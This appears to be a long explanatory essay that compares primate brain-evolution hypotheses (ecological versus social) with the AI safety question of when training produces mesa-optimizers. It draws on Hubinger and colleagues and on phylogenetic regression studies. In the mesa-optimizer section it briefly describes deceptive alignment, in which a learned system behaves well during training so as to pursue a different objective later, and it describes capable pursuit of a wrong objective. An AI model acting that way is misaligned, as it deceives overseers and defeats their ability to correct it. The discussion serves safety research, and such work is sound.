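# Ecological and Social Selection Pressures and Their Counterparts in AI Training

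## The two hypotheses about brains and the idea of a mesa-optimizer

Primates typically have larger brains for their body size than other mammals, and biologists have argued for decades about why. In *The Social Brain Hypothesis*, the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar (1998) put the adult human brain at about 2% of body weight and about 20% of energy intake. Natural selection would not normally keep an organ that uses so much energy unless its benefits outweighed the energy used. Two explanations of those benefits dominate the literature. According to the ecological intelligence hypothesis, large brains helped primates mainly to find and extract food, or to cope with variable habitats. The main benefit according to the social brain hypothesis was in dealing with other members of the group, who may be rivals one day and allies the next.

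A similar question arises in artificial intelligence. Developers set a task and a score, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network until it scores well, somewhat as natural selection adjusted brains. Selection produced a human brain that can imagine several courses of action, compare them and pursue ends of its own. AI safety researchers want to know which kinds of training would produce networks that do the same. If biologists could establish whether scattered food or clever group-mates produced planning in animals, developers might look for the counterpart of that pressure in a training run.

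### Fruit trees: the ecological hypothesis

The classic example comes from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where the primatologist Katharine Milton began watching monkeys in the 1970s. Her Scientific American article *Diet and Primate Evolution* compares howler monkeys with spider monkeys. The two species are about the same size, live entirely in trees and eat almost nothing but plants. Howlers eat mainly young leaves, while spider monkeys eat mainly ripe fruit, which is scarce, seasonal and grows on trees far apart. A spider monkey often visits five, ten or more large fruit trees a day, compared with one or perhaps two for a howler.

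Milton first found that food passes through howlers more slowly than through spider monkeys. Howlers took about 20 hours to begin passing plastic markers that she had hidden in their food, and spider monkeys took about four. The slow passage helps howlers live on a poor diet because it gives bacteria in their long colons time to ferment fibre, and this fermentation may supply as much as 31% of their daily energy. Milton then found that the spider monkey's brain weighed about twice as much as the howler's. She proposed that the extra tissue helps spider monkeys remember where fruit trees are and when their fruit will ripen.

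Clutton-Brock and Harvey (1980), in *Primates, brains and ecology*, found the same contrast statistically. Within primate families, leaf-eaters have comparatively smaller brains than fruit-eaters, and brain size also varies with home range size. Zuberbühler and Janmaat, in *Foraging Cognition in Nonhuman Primates*, credit Milton with developing the "ecological intelligence" hypothesis in 1981. In other versions of the hypothesis, the main demand is the mental map that a large range requires, or the skill needed to reach hidden food such as termites in a mound.

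Even Milton's comparison of spider monkeys and howlers cannot show whether diet or social life accounts for the difference in brain size, because the two species differ in both. Spider monkeys look for fruit in small parties whose membership keeps changing, while howlers travel as one cohesive group along familiar routes. Milton herself noted that a bigger brain would help spider monkeys recognize their companions and interpret calls about food.

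Biologists usually count predators as an ecological pressure too. *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, a paper on human brain evolution, lists predators and parasites with climate and diet among the ecological explanations, and *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, a study of wild fish, treats predation as an alternative to the social account. The boundary is therefore between an animal's own group or species and the rest of the world, including things that react to the animal. Leopards, for example, react to the monkeys they stalk and evolve in response to their prey, but the pressure they exert is still ecological.

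### Rivals and allies: the social hypothesis

Before the 1980s most researchers assumed that intelligence had evolved to deal with the physical world and that complex societies were a by-product. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, traces the opposing view to Michael Chance and Allan Mead, who suggested in 1953 that the manoeuvring of male baboons might select for intelligence, and to Alison Jolly. The lemurs Jolly studied in the 1960s were highly social but seemed inept with objects. In 1966 she suggested that intelligence followed from social life, rather than the other way round.

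The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, developed this into a full argument. Apes solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory, but he knew of no wild ape that had needed such reasoning for a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with probes, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying, and Humphrey thought that such inherited techniques could even substitute for individual cleverness. He illustrated the ecological view with Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, and argued that life became really difficult for Crusoe when Man Friday arrived.

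The difficulty is that when an animal acts to change a companion's behaviour, the companion adjusts and the animal must adjust again, so its evidence goes out of date partly because of its own actions. Humphrey compared this to chess and described the forward planning it requires as a decision tree, with its root in the present situation and a branch for each move and reply under consideration. He also proposed a mechanism that works across generations. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding community, so any heritable gain in outwitting them spreads, and later generations face cleverer rivals. Humphrey called this a "ratchet" and expected it to stop when social disputes took up more time than animals could spare.

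In 1988 Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected the early papers and newer field studies in a book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, whose title became a name for the idea. In one of their examples, a young monkey sees an adult monopolizing a good source of food and screams. Its mother, who outranks the adult, drives the adult away, leaving the food to the youngster. The label also covers friendlier behaviour, such as grooming a future ally or making up after a fight.

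Byrne argues that the scream need not be a plan, though it looks like one. Most recorded deceptions, he says, could come from fast learning after a lucky coincidence, provided the animal already knows a good deal about who ranks where and who helps whom. A youngster that once screamed in real fear and ended up with the food might do it again. It would need a good memory, but it wouldn't need to have any idea what its mother thinks or compare possible futures.

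The same doubt applies to foraging. Zuberbühler and Janmaat describe wild mangabeys that revisit individual trees according to how well they fed there before. This is good evidence of memory, but the evidence for anything more elaborate is weaker. In one field experiment, capuchin monkeys generally went to the nearer of two feeding sites even when the farther one held up to 12 times as much food, although they may have been allowing for the risk that competitors would get there first. Baboons that met a neighbouring group on their usual route waited or gave up their goal instead of taking a detour.

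Dunbar quantified the social hypothesis by using group size as a rough index of social complexity. He concentrated on the neocortex, which accounts for most of the brain's expansion in primates. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), he found that relative neocortex volume correlated with group size but not with the ecological variables. He suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of. Later regressions cast doubt on this result, and Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, in *Why big brains?* (2021), found support in primates for both dietary and social explanations of brain size.

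### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the vocabulary for the corresponding question in AI. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective the system represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training shapes image classifiers to make few errors, but most of them aren't optimizers either, because they apply what they learned without searching.

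A base optimizer is the process that selects a learned system. In machine learning this is usually gradient descent, which changes a network's weights in small steps that improve its score. In the biological analogy it is natural selection. A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that itself searches among options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. (Hubinger and colleagues took *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*.) Planning means choosing an action by forming possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their predicted consequences. Humphrey's decision tree describes planning, and a network that had learned to plan this way, scoring each branch against an internal objective, would be a mesa-optimizer. A monkey that repeats a scream because the last one brought food is not planning, even if its behavior looks cunning.

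Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to show how the two objectives can differ. Natural selection favours genetic fitness. Plants promote it by following fixed rules that selection has tuned, while humans search for ways to get what they value. Few humans value the frequency of their genes, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

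Safety researchers worry that training rewards good results on the training tasks, whatever objective produced them. Suppose an agent learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the red-seeker will go to the furniture, using the navigational skill it learned in training. This failure is more dangerous than incompetence because the system pursues the wrong objective capably. A sufficiently capable mesa-optimizer might also behave well during training in order to pursue a different objective later, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Internal search might arise even where no developer intended it, and Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions that lead to it as very poorly understood in 2019.

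### A toy model of when search pays

Hubinger and colleagues expect a varied training environment to favour mesa-optimizers, and they support this with a simple model. In the model, good performance requires a certain amount of selection, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can do this selection in advance by tuning fixed responses, or the learned system can do it at run time by searching once it has detected which situation it is in.

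Let P be the total training effort and N the number of distinct situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Let x be the amount of search that the learned system does in each situation, and f(x) the training effort it takes to build a system capable of that much search. The rest of the training effort, P − f(x), goes into tuning. Because no two situations share a policy, the tuning has to spread over all N of them, and each receives (P − f(x))/N. Run-time search needs no such division, since the system applies all of it to the situation at hand. The best amount of search, x*, is therefore the value of x that maximizes

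(P − f(x))/N + x

as long as f(x) is no greater than P. If f is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the maximum lies where f′(x) = N. The reason is simple. Another unit of search adds one unit of performance in every situation, and tuning would need N units of effort to achieve the same, so it makes sense to keep building search until the next unit costs more than N. Total training effort drops out of this condition and matters only when it runs out.

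The paper leaves f unspecified. Take f(x) = 10x² and P = 10,000. Then f′(x) = 20x, and x* = N/20.

| Distinct situations (N) | Best amount of search (x*) | Training effort spent on search | Total per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 (capped) | 10,000 | 31.6 | 10 |

With ten situations, search adds only a quarter of a unit to a performance of 1,000. With a thousand situations, the formula would give x* = 50, but that much search would take 25,000 units of training effort and only 10,000 are available. All 10,000 therefore go into building the searcher, which limits x to the square root of 1,000, about 31.6. The system still does about three times as well as it would with tuning alone.

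The result depends heavily on the assumption that f does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues defend it on the ground that search is a general procedure that looks much the same in any environment, though they grant that the independence will not be complete. If the cost of search instead grew in proportion to variety, with f(x) = Nx²/10 (equal to the old cost at N = 100), N would cancel from everything that involves x, and the best amount of search would be 5 whether there were ten situations or a thousand. This cost is plausible, since a planner needs to predict what its actions will do, and a world with more kinds of situation may demand a larger predictive model.

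Other assumptions are easier to accept in a sketch but still matter. Real situations share structure, so assuming that each needs a "completely different policy" overstates how much tuning is required. The paper acknowledges that N is vague, since a thousand mazes could count as a thousand situations or as one, depending on how finely one divides them. Adding tuning and search together assumes that a bit of one is interchangeable with a bit of the other. The learned system's computing power also limits x.

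The model also assumes that training will find the best mixture. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. Suppose that search requires 1,000 units of effort before it begins to work. At N = 100, a searcher with x = 5 then reaches a total of 92.5, while plain tuning reaches 100. Small steps may never lead to a complete searcher, even where one would perform much better. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way search could arise without variety. A compact maze-solving procedure can be shorter to specify than a long list of turns, so a base optimizer with a strong bias towards short solutions might produce a general maze-solver from training on a single maze.

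The formula does not distinguish ecological from social pressure. A forest with many kinds of terrain raises N, and so does a succession of rivals with different habits. The formula also has no term for Humphrey's ratchet, in which the challenge gets harder because the learner improves. Hubinger and colleagues discuss other minds separately, arguing that a system that models humans may acquire machinery for optimization in the process.

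### What to ask of a training setup

The words "ecological" and "social" do not transfer to machine learning just because a game contains trees or opponents. A scripted enemy that repeats one routine is closer to bad weather than to a rival. To see which pressure a training setup resembles, if either, one needs answers to five questions:

- What varies between episodes? It may be the layout, the goal, the rules or the other agents. What counts towards N is variety that calls for different behaviour, and ten thousand levels that yield to one rule supply very little of it.
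- Does the challenge respond to the learner? A fixed set of mazes does not. An opponent that keeps learning does, and so does a program that picks harder levels as the score rises, although no social partner is involved.
- Does success require modelling another agent? Sometimes a learner can beat an opponent with a fixed routine and never needs to predict what the opponent wants or knows.
- Do the learner's acts have consequences? In a game, a move changes the positions that follow. In a task that consists of predicting recorded data, a guess affects the score and leaves the next item as it was, so there may be less to plan about.
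- Did researchers measure planning inside the network, or infer it from behaviour? Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so clever behaviour alone cannot decide the matter. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as an intended move out of the network's internal activity, and then alter that activity to see whether the behaviour changes.

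### From primate data to a prediction about AI

Predicting mesa-optimizers from the history of primate brains requires four claims to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%.

1. The correlation is robust. Brain size must go with group size, or with diet, across different samples, brain measures and statistical methods. So far the regressions disagree.

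2. The correlation is causal. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, acknowledge that virtually all studies of the subject rest on correlations. Zuberbühler and Janmaat point out that the arrow could run the other way, with brains that grew for non-social reasons making larger groups possible. Social and ecological traits also come bundled. When Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, analysed behaviour across 68 primate genera, tool use and extractive foraging fell into the same statistical component as deception and coalitions.

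3. Brain size tracks planning. Dunbar and Shultz complain that researchers have failed to specify how brain size affects cognition, and by their later count fewer than two dozen of some 250 primate species had taken the relevant cognitive tests. Byrne adds that much of the brain runs the body and the senses, and that no part of it is a dedicated thinking machine. A pressure that enlarged the brain might have bought better memory, as in both the fruit-tree and the scream examples, and little or no planning.

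4. The pressure has a true counterpart in training. A similar task is not enough, because the base optimizers differ. Natural selection acts on DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck pushes brains towards compact solutions such as search. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, with no such bottleneck. A network could therefore face the spider monkey's problem, or the young monkey's, and solve it with a large store of tuned responses.

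## Diet, group size and brain size in primates

Comparing two species, such as spider monkeys and howlers, cannot separate the effects of diet from those of social life, so biologists usually compare many species at once. If fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters that live in groups of the same size, diet looks important. If brain size rises with group size among species that eat the same things, social life looks important. Biologists have made such comparisons dozens of times since 1980 and have reached opposite conclusions, often from overlapping data.

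### How phylogenetic regression works

An ordinary regression treats each species as independent evidence, but related species share ancestry and are not independent. If an ancestral monkey species began eating leaves and evolved a smaller brain, it might leave ten descendant species that all eat leaves and have small brains. A scatter plot would show ten points supporting a link between leaf-eating and small brains, even though diet and brain size changed together only once, which may have been a coincidence.

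Phylogenetic regression allows for this. Biologists usually call it PGLS, for phylogenetic generalized least squares. A typical equation for species *i* is

log(brainᵢ) = a + b₁ log(bodyᵢ) + b₂ fruitᵢ + b₃ log(groupᵢ) + eᵢ

The slopes b₁, b₂ and b₃ measure how brain size changes with each predictor when the others stay the same, and eᵢ is the error, the part of brain size that the predictors don't explain. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors of different species are independent. PGLS assumes that close relatives have similar errors, and it uses the family tree to calculate the expected similarity. If brain size drifts at random along each branch (Brownian motion), two species share the drift that happened before their lineages split, so the covariance of their errors is proportional to the length of branch they have in common.

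Take three living species on a tree of height 1. A and B share nine-tenths of their history, and C split off at the root:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The regression uses this matrix to discount repeated evidence. For example, an ordinary average would give each species a third of the weight. An average estimated with the matrix above gives A and B about 26% each and C about 49%, so the two very close relatives together count for little more than one species.

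Brain sizes may not follow the tree this closely. Pagel's lambda (λ), a number between 0 and 1, adjusts for that by multiplying every off-diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. The software finds the value of λ that makes the data most probable. At λ = 0 the method becomes ordinary regression, and at λ = 1 it leaves the tree's covariances unchanged. With λ = 0.5 the covariance of A and B falls to 0.45, and the weights become 29%, 29% and 42%. In studies of whole-brain size in primates, λ is usually close to 1, which means that relatives resemble each other about as much as they would if brain size had drifted randomly along the tree.

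The equation includes body size because larger bodies need larger brains to run them. With body weight included, b₂ compares fruit-eaters with leaf-eaters of the same weight. Many older studies instead regressed brain size on body size, kept the residuals as "relative brain size", and then looked for correlations between those residuals and diet or group size. This biases the results when body size correlates with the other predictors, because the first step attributes their shared effect to body size alone. Home range is an obvious example, since an extra hectare is a much larger change for a 50-gram mouse lemur than for an 85-kilogram gorilla.

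Body size explains most of the variation in brain size among primates. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) found that body weight alone accounted for 94% of the variation across 40 species. A 2017 reanalysis by Powell, Isler and Barton, *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, put the figure at 77% in one dataset and 73% in another. Some of the gap probably comes from how each team calculated the percentage, which has no single agreed definition in phylogenetic regression. Body size therefore leaves between 6% and 27% of the variation for the two hypotheses to explain. When Powell and colleagues added five behavioural and ecological predictors to body size, the percentages rose only from 77 to 80 and from 73 to 75.

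### Group size in 1992, fruit in 2017

Dunbar's 1992 study of 38 primate genera linked group size, but not ecology, to the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The study did not correct for shared ancestry. Alex DeCasien, an anthropologist at New York University, recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that Dunbar's plots of this ratio against group size and against fruit in the diet convinced her as an undergraduate.

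She began to doubt the result as a doctoral student, when she looked up how brain size varied with mating system. A 2006 study had found the largest brains in monogamous species, but a 2007 study by Shultz and Dunbar had found them in species whose groups contain several breeding males and several breeding females. Both studies presented their results as support for the social brain hypothesis, on the grounds that the most complex social system should go with the largest brain.

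DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) then ran the comparison on more than 140 species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. Most earlier studies had fewer than 50. They left humans out because human brains are exceptionally large and human societies have no clear typical group size or mating system, as DeCasien explained in TheScienceBreaker. They tested whether body size, diet category, group size, social system and mating system predicted the size of the whole brain, and only body size and diet did. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters after correcting for body size and ancestry, according to KPBS's *What Gave Some Primates Bigger Brains?* (2017). Omnivores had slightly larger brains than leaf-eaters but significantly smaller ones than fruit-eaters, possibly because many omnivores eat insects, which can be as abundant and easy to get as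 leaves.

The biological anthropologist Robert Martin told Scientific American's *Food for Thought* that the paper "effectively eliminates" the social theory. Dunbar disagreed. In a reply that KPBS printed, he argued that diet and group size could both contribute to brain size, and that DeCasien and colleagues should have looked at the neocortex. DeCasien accepted that diet and social life had probably evolved together.

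Powell and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the data. They used two compilations of primate behaviour, a new one by Isler and an older one by Nunn and van Schaik, and paired both with the same brain measurements. The five predictors were home range, group size, diet (leaf-eater or not), activity by day or night, and life on the ground or in trees. In Isler's data, larger brains were associated with larger home ranges and daytime activity. In the older data, only home range was significant. Restricting both compilations to the same species did not make the results agree. Diet became the significant predictor in Isler's data, while home range remained the significant one in the older data.

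The two compilations differ partly because each lists a single value per species for traits that vary widely in the wild. Groups of yellow baboons ranged from 8 to 44 animals within one study population. Across all baboons, estimates of group size vary about twentyfold and estimates of home range about a hundredfold.

Home range was still the most consistent of the five, appearing in all seven of the best-supported models for the full datasets, while group size appeared in two. Group size did better when Powell and colleagues included only the species in Stephan and colleagues' 1981 collection of brain-part measurements. The best model then contained group size and leaf-eating, whichever compilation they used. The Stephan collection is the main source of evidence for the social brain hypothesis, so the choice of species seems to have favoured that hypothesis. Dunbar's point about the neocortex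 cannot explain this, because Powell and colleagues used whole-brain volume throughout.

### Sixty-three models of the same forty species

Wartel and colleagues varied the predictors instead. They used 40 species with complete data and six predictors common in the literature: the number of females in a group, the number of males, lifespan, age at female maturity, the rate at which researchers report new behaviours ("innovation"), and the percentage of fruit in the diet. They ran all 63 possible combinations (2⁶ − 1) for the whole brain and again for the neocortex, with female body weight in every model. Each predictor therefore appears in 32 models per brain measure. The table counts the models in which each predictor was not significant (p > 0.05).

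| Predictor | Whole brain: not significant | Neocortex: not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in diet | 6 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Female group size | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Male group size | 30 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Lifespan | 6 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
| Age at female maturity | 30 of 32 | 21 of 32 |
| Innovation | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Across the same 40 species, whole-brain size was usually linked to fruit in the diet but not to group size, while the reverse was true of neocortex size. Even with the same brain measure, the result could depend on which other predictors the model included. For female group size and whole-brain size, p was 0.017 with one set of other predictors and 0.540 with another.

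Wartel and colleagues conclude that the data give no reason to single out any of these hypotheses, but their table shows a more consistent pattern than that suggests. Fruit missed significance in six whole-brain models, but p never exceeded 0.061. For female group size, p stayed below about 0.015 in every neocortex model. Wartel and colleagues discount the group-size result partly because researchers have tested so many variables on primate brains that some will reach significance by chance. The 32 models also cover the same 40 species, so they are far from 32 independent confirmations. Still, the two strong results match earlier reports by DeCasien and colleagues, who linked fruit to whole-brain size, and by Dunbar, who linked group size to the neocortex.

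Swapping the data did more damage to DeCasien's conclusions. When Wartel and colleagues kept DeCasien's brain measurements but used diet and group-size averages pooled from several sources, the effect of fruit was no longer significant. When they kept DeCasien's diet and group-size figures but replaced the brain measurements, group size was significant and diet was not, the reverse of DeCasien's result. The replacement brain data came largely from the Stephan collection, so the species that supported an effect of group size in Powell's analysis may have done so here too.

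They also recalculated Dunbar's number, the figure of 150 often cited as a natural limit on human group size. Dunbar had fitted a line that predicts a primate's group size from its neocortex ratio, then read off the value for humans. With more data and a correction for ancestry, the prediction fell from 150 to 22, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.000001 to 309,856,548. The interval is lopsided because the regression uses logarithms, and converting back to numbers of individuals stretches the upper end. It includes 150 and the size of every primate group ever observed. The calculation also ignores where humans sit on the family tree, which might have narrowed the interval somewhat. The regression can't provide evidence for a limit near 150, so any such evidence would have to come from studies of people.

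### Later studies that found effects of both

Two later studies with larger samples than Wartel's found some evidence for both explanations. Chambers and colleagues analysed 83 primate species. Their best model of whole-brain size included group size and dietary breadth (the number of kinds of food a species eats), along with gestation length, lifespan and weaning age. The effect of group size was small. They estimated that doubling group size is associated with a brain about 3% larger. Ecological models without social variables also fitted better than social models without ecological ones.

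Their neocortex results fit poorly with Dunbar's social brain hypothesis. In the 52 species with neocortex data, the best model included diet, home range, lifespan and weaning age, but neither of their two social measures. Fruit-eaters had relatively smaller neocortices than leaf-eaters. In 85 species of carnivores, Chambers and colleagues also found no support for the hypothesis. Home range predicted cerebellum size, but fertility was the only significant predictor of whole-brain size besides body weight.

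Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, questioned the method itself. Standard PGLS relates a species' brain to its present diet and present group, as if brains adapted instantly. A monkey whose ancestors switched to leaves a million years ago counts the same as one whose ancestors switched twenty million years ago. Grabowski and colleagues used a model in which brain size moves gradually towards the best value for a way of life:

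dy = −α(y − θ)dt + b dx + σ dB

Here y is the logarithm of brain size and θ is its best value, given the species' diet and social life. The gap between them closes at a rate set by α. The term b dx adds the immediate effect of a change in body size, and σ dB adds random drift. Half the gap closes in one half-life, ln 2/α, and three-quarters closes in two. The predicted brain size therefore depends on how long a lineage has had its current diet and social life.

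Across 128 species, the best model of brain size included specialised leaf-eating, mating system and group size, which together explained about a third of the variation not explained by body size. Shifts to leaf-eating were associated with relatively smaller brains, and shifts to more complex social systems with relatively larger ones. A shift from males whose ranges overlap those of several solitary females to groups with many breeding males and females corresponded to a threefold difference in relative brain size over the 73 million years covered by the evolutionary tree. A shift to leaf-eating within such groups corresponded to a reduction of almost half. This comparison is much better evidence for the social effect than for the dietary one, because the estimate for mating system is about four standard errors from zero, while the estimate for leaf-eating is only slightly more than one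 standard error from zero.

The estimated half-life for primates as a whole was about 190 million years, far longer than primates have existed, so the data show that lineages are evolving in different directions but are not enough to estimate the brain sizes they are evolving toward. In the monkeys of Central and South America, the half-life was only about 1.3 million years, and diet and mating system accounted for 93% of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. With 32 species divided among six combinations of diet and mating system, overfitting may have partly inflated that figure.

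"Both diet and sociality" also means different things in the two papers. Chambers and colleagues found a social effect from larger groups and a dietary effect from variety of food. Grabowski and colleagues found a social effect from mating system, and smaller brains in species that eat leaves. Group size had a slight negative effect in their analysis, which they trace to lemurs and their relatives.

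### The case for comparing species

Shultz and Dunbar offer the best defence of this research, arguing that much of the disagreement disappears when studies are separated by the brain measure they used. They counted the results of 44 published studies. Among studies of relative brain size, six of the seven that tested leaf-eating linked it to smaller brains, but only seven out of fifteen found a link with social life. Among studies of the neocortex ratio, all six that tested social life found a link, but only one out of five found a link with ecology.

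Shultz and Dunbar also object to the routine correction for body size. A hypothesis about thinking concerns how much information a brain can process, which in their view depends on its absolute size and structure. A regression that includes body weight asks instead whether a species has more brain than is usual for its weight. A lineage whose bodies shrank while its brains stayed the same would score higher on that measure without any selection on the brain. They think the corrected measure mainly reflects whether an animal can afford the brain it has, which would explain why it tracks diet. (Whether either measure says much about planning is a separate problem.)

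This account of the field is reasonable and testable, and it fits Wartel's table, where fruit is a good predictor of whole-brain size and female group size is a good predictor of neocortex size. However, studies of primate brain parts draw heavily on the Stephan collection, so six agreeing studies may amount to fewer than six independent tests. Shultz and Dunbar also warn that many of the datasets overlap and that researchers tend not to report null results. The neocortex analysis by Chambers and colleagues, which appeared the year before, contradicts this account.

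### What group size fails to measure

Another defence of the social brain hypothesis is that studies have measured social life poorly. Group size is easy to count, but it matters to the hypothesis only if larger groups make life harder to manage. In *The meaning of social complexity*, Lein, Aprili and colleagues (2025) tested the consequences of using such measures in a simulated world where they knew that social life had driven the evolution of memory.

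In the model, animals compete for food in a hawk-dove game, in which each of two animals either fights (hawk) or gives way (dove). A hawk that meets a dove takes all the food, and two doves share it. When two hawks fight, the stronger wins, but both are harmed. An animal does not know its own strength, but it can see its opponent's and remember past fights. It gives way if it remembers losing to an animal no stronger than its opponent, and fights if it remembers beating one at least as strong. Otherwise it chooses at random. A larger memory therefore leads to better decisions but uses more energy, so memory evolves toward the size with the greatest net benefit.

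Lein and colleagues simulated 200 species that differed in only three respects: the number of animals in the group, the number each animal interacts with, and the number of interactions in a lifetime. Across all 200, memory increased with each of the three. They then looked at subsets of the kind a biologist might happen to study:

- Among the 40 species with the fewest interactions (100 per lifetime), group size had no relation to memory. Among species with 500 interactions the correlation was 0.59.
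- Among the 100 species whose members had at least 16 partners, the number of partners had no relation to memory. Most of the benefit of a larger memory had come at lower numbers.
- In a set of 28 species that had either many partners and few interactions or few partners and many interactions, memory fell as interactions increased, the opposite of the true relation.

A biologist with any of these subsets would have reported evidence against the social brain hypothesis in a world where it was true. Lein and colleagues propose defining social complexity by its effect, so that an environment is more complex if an animal needs more cognitive investment to do equally well in it. They could not derive a formula for social complexity even in their own model, which has three variables and one kind of decision.

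The simulation assumes that social pressure drove memory, so it can show how a real effect might go undetected, but it gives no evidence that the effect exists in primates. The ecological measure is also limited, because the percentage of fruit in a diet does not measure how far apart the trees are or how predictably their fruit ripens.

Evidence from other animals suggests that the right measure of social life differs between taxonomic groups. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* recounts that researchers have linked large brains in birds to long-term monogamous pairs, which fits poorly with group size as a general index. Lein and colleagues point to whales and dolphins, whose brains are largest in species with groups of intermediate size, and to social insects, where division of labour may make an individual's life simpler. In *Problems with using comparative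 analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022) compared measurements for more than 1,000 bird species and found that estimates of brain and body size varied substantially between datasets. With data this inconsistent, correlations with brain size would be unreliable even if social life were measured perfectly.

### Why a stable correlation would not be enough

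Better data might show which correlations are real, but would still leave open what caused them. Anyone hoping to reproduce the selection pressure in a training run needs to know the cause.

The link between fruit and brain size is hard to interpret. Finding fruit may have selected for better memory, or brains may have grown for another reason, such as social life, and larger-brained species then needed a richer diet. DeCasien described a loop to Scientific American in which fruit provides the energy for a larger brain and the larger brain helps find more fruit. Grabowski and colleagues suggest instead that leaf-eaters' brains became smaller because a large gut left less energy for the brain. They also offer a second reading of their result, in which the search for fruit had kept primate brains large and leaf-eaters' brains shrank once they no longer needed to search. Both readings predict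 small brains in leaf-eaters, but only in the second did foraging select for intelligence.

Shared causes are just as much of a problem. Larger groups need larger home ranges, so home range could correlate with brain size even if ranging had never selected for anything. Including both variables in a regression does not necessarily solve this. Suppose that social demands alone determine brain size, apart from random noise, and that these demands have a variance of 1 across species. Suppose also that group size reflects them with an error variance of 2, and home range with an error variance of 0.5. A regression on both would give home range a slope of about 0.57 and group size a slope of about 0.14. Home range would look four times as important as group size even though ecology had no effect. If group size were the more accurate measure, the same kind of error would favour the social hypothesis,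 and nobody knows which measure is more accurate in the primate data.

Shultz and Dunbar try to separate causes from constraints with path analysis, which fits a network of regressions between variables. In their results, group size predicts neocortex size, while fruit-eating is associated with the size of the rest of the brain. Powell and colleagues had already argued that path analysis cannot separate causes from constraints. The method arranges regression coefficients according to a causal model that the researcher supplies, and any instability in the data also affects its results.

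Timing is more promising evidence, because a cause has to come before its effect. Shultz and Dunbar note that stable groups arose when primates shifted from being active at night to being active by day, whereas tool use and the extraction of hidden food appear in only a few lineages, most of them recent. They infer that social life came first and that cleverer foraging used abilities that had evolved for social life. This argument works reasonably well against tool use, but less well against Milton's version of the ecological hypothesis. Grabowski and colleagues reconstruct fruit as the probable ancestral diet of the haplorhines, the branch that contains monkeys and apes, so foraging for ripe fruit probably began long before tool use.

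## Brain size, neuron counts and parameter counts as measures of planning

Regressions that link brain size to fruit-eating or group size use brain size as a proxy for cognitive ability. They help predict where planning evolves only if planning increases with brain size, and biologists use several measures of brain size that give conflicting results.

### Four measures of a brain

The simplest measure is absolute brain size, in grams or millilitres. It rises with body size, so many researchers use relative brain size instead. A common measure of this is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass typical of a mammal with its body mass. With both masses in grams, the typical brain mass is 0.12 × (body mass)^0.67. Dunbar's neocortex ratio compares the size of the neocortex with that of the rest of the brain.

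Neuron count is a newer measure. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quick way to estimate it. They dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that belonged to neurons, counted a small sample under a microscope and scaled up the result to estimate the total. Herculano-Houzel's group later counted neurons in many mammals, and Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted them in birds in 2016. The table lists these counts alongside EQs calculated from typical body weights. The constants in the EQ formula come from mammals, so the EQs for the two birds are rough.

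| Species | Brain mass | EQ | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 1.3 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 7.1 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 2.1 | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.7 | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.0 | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

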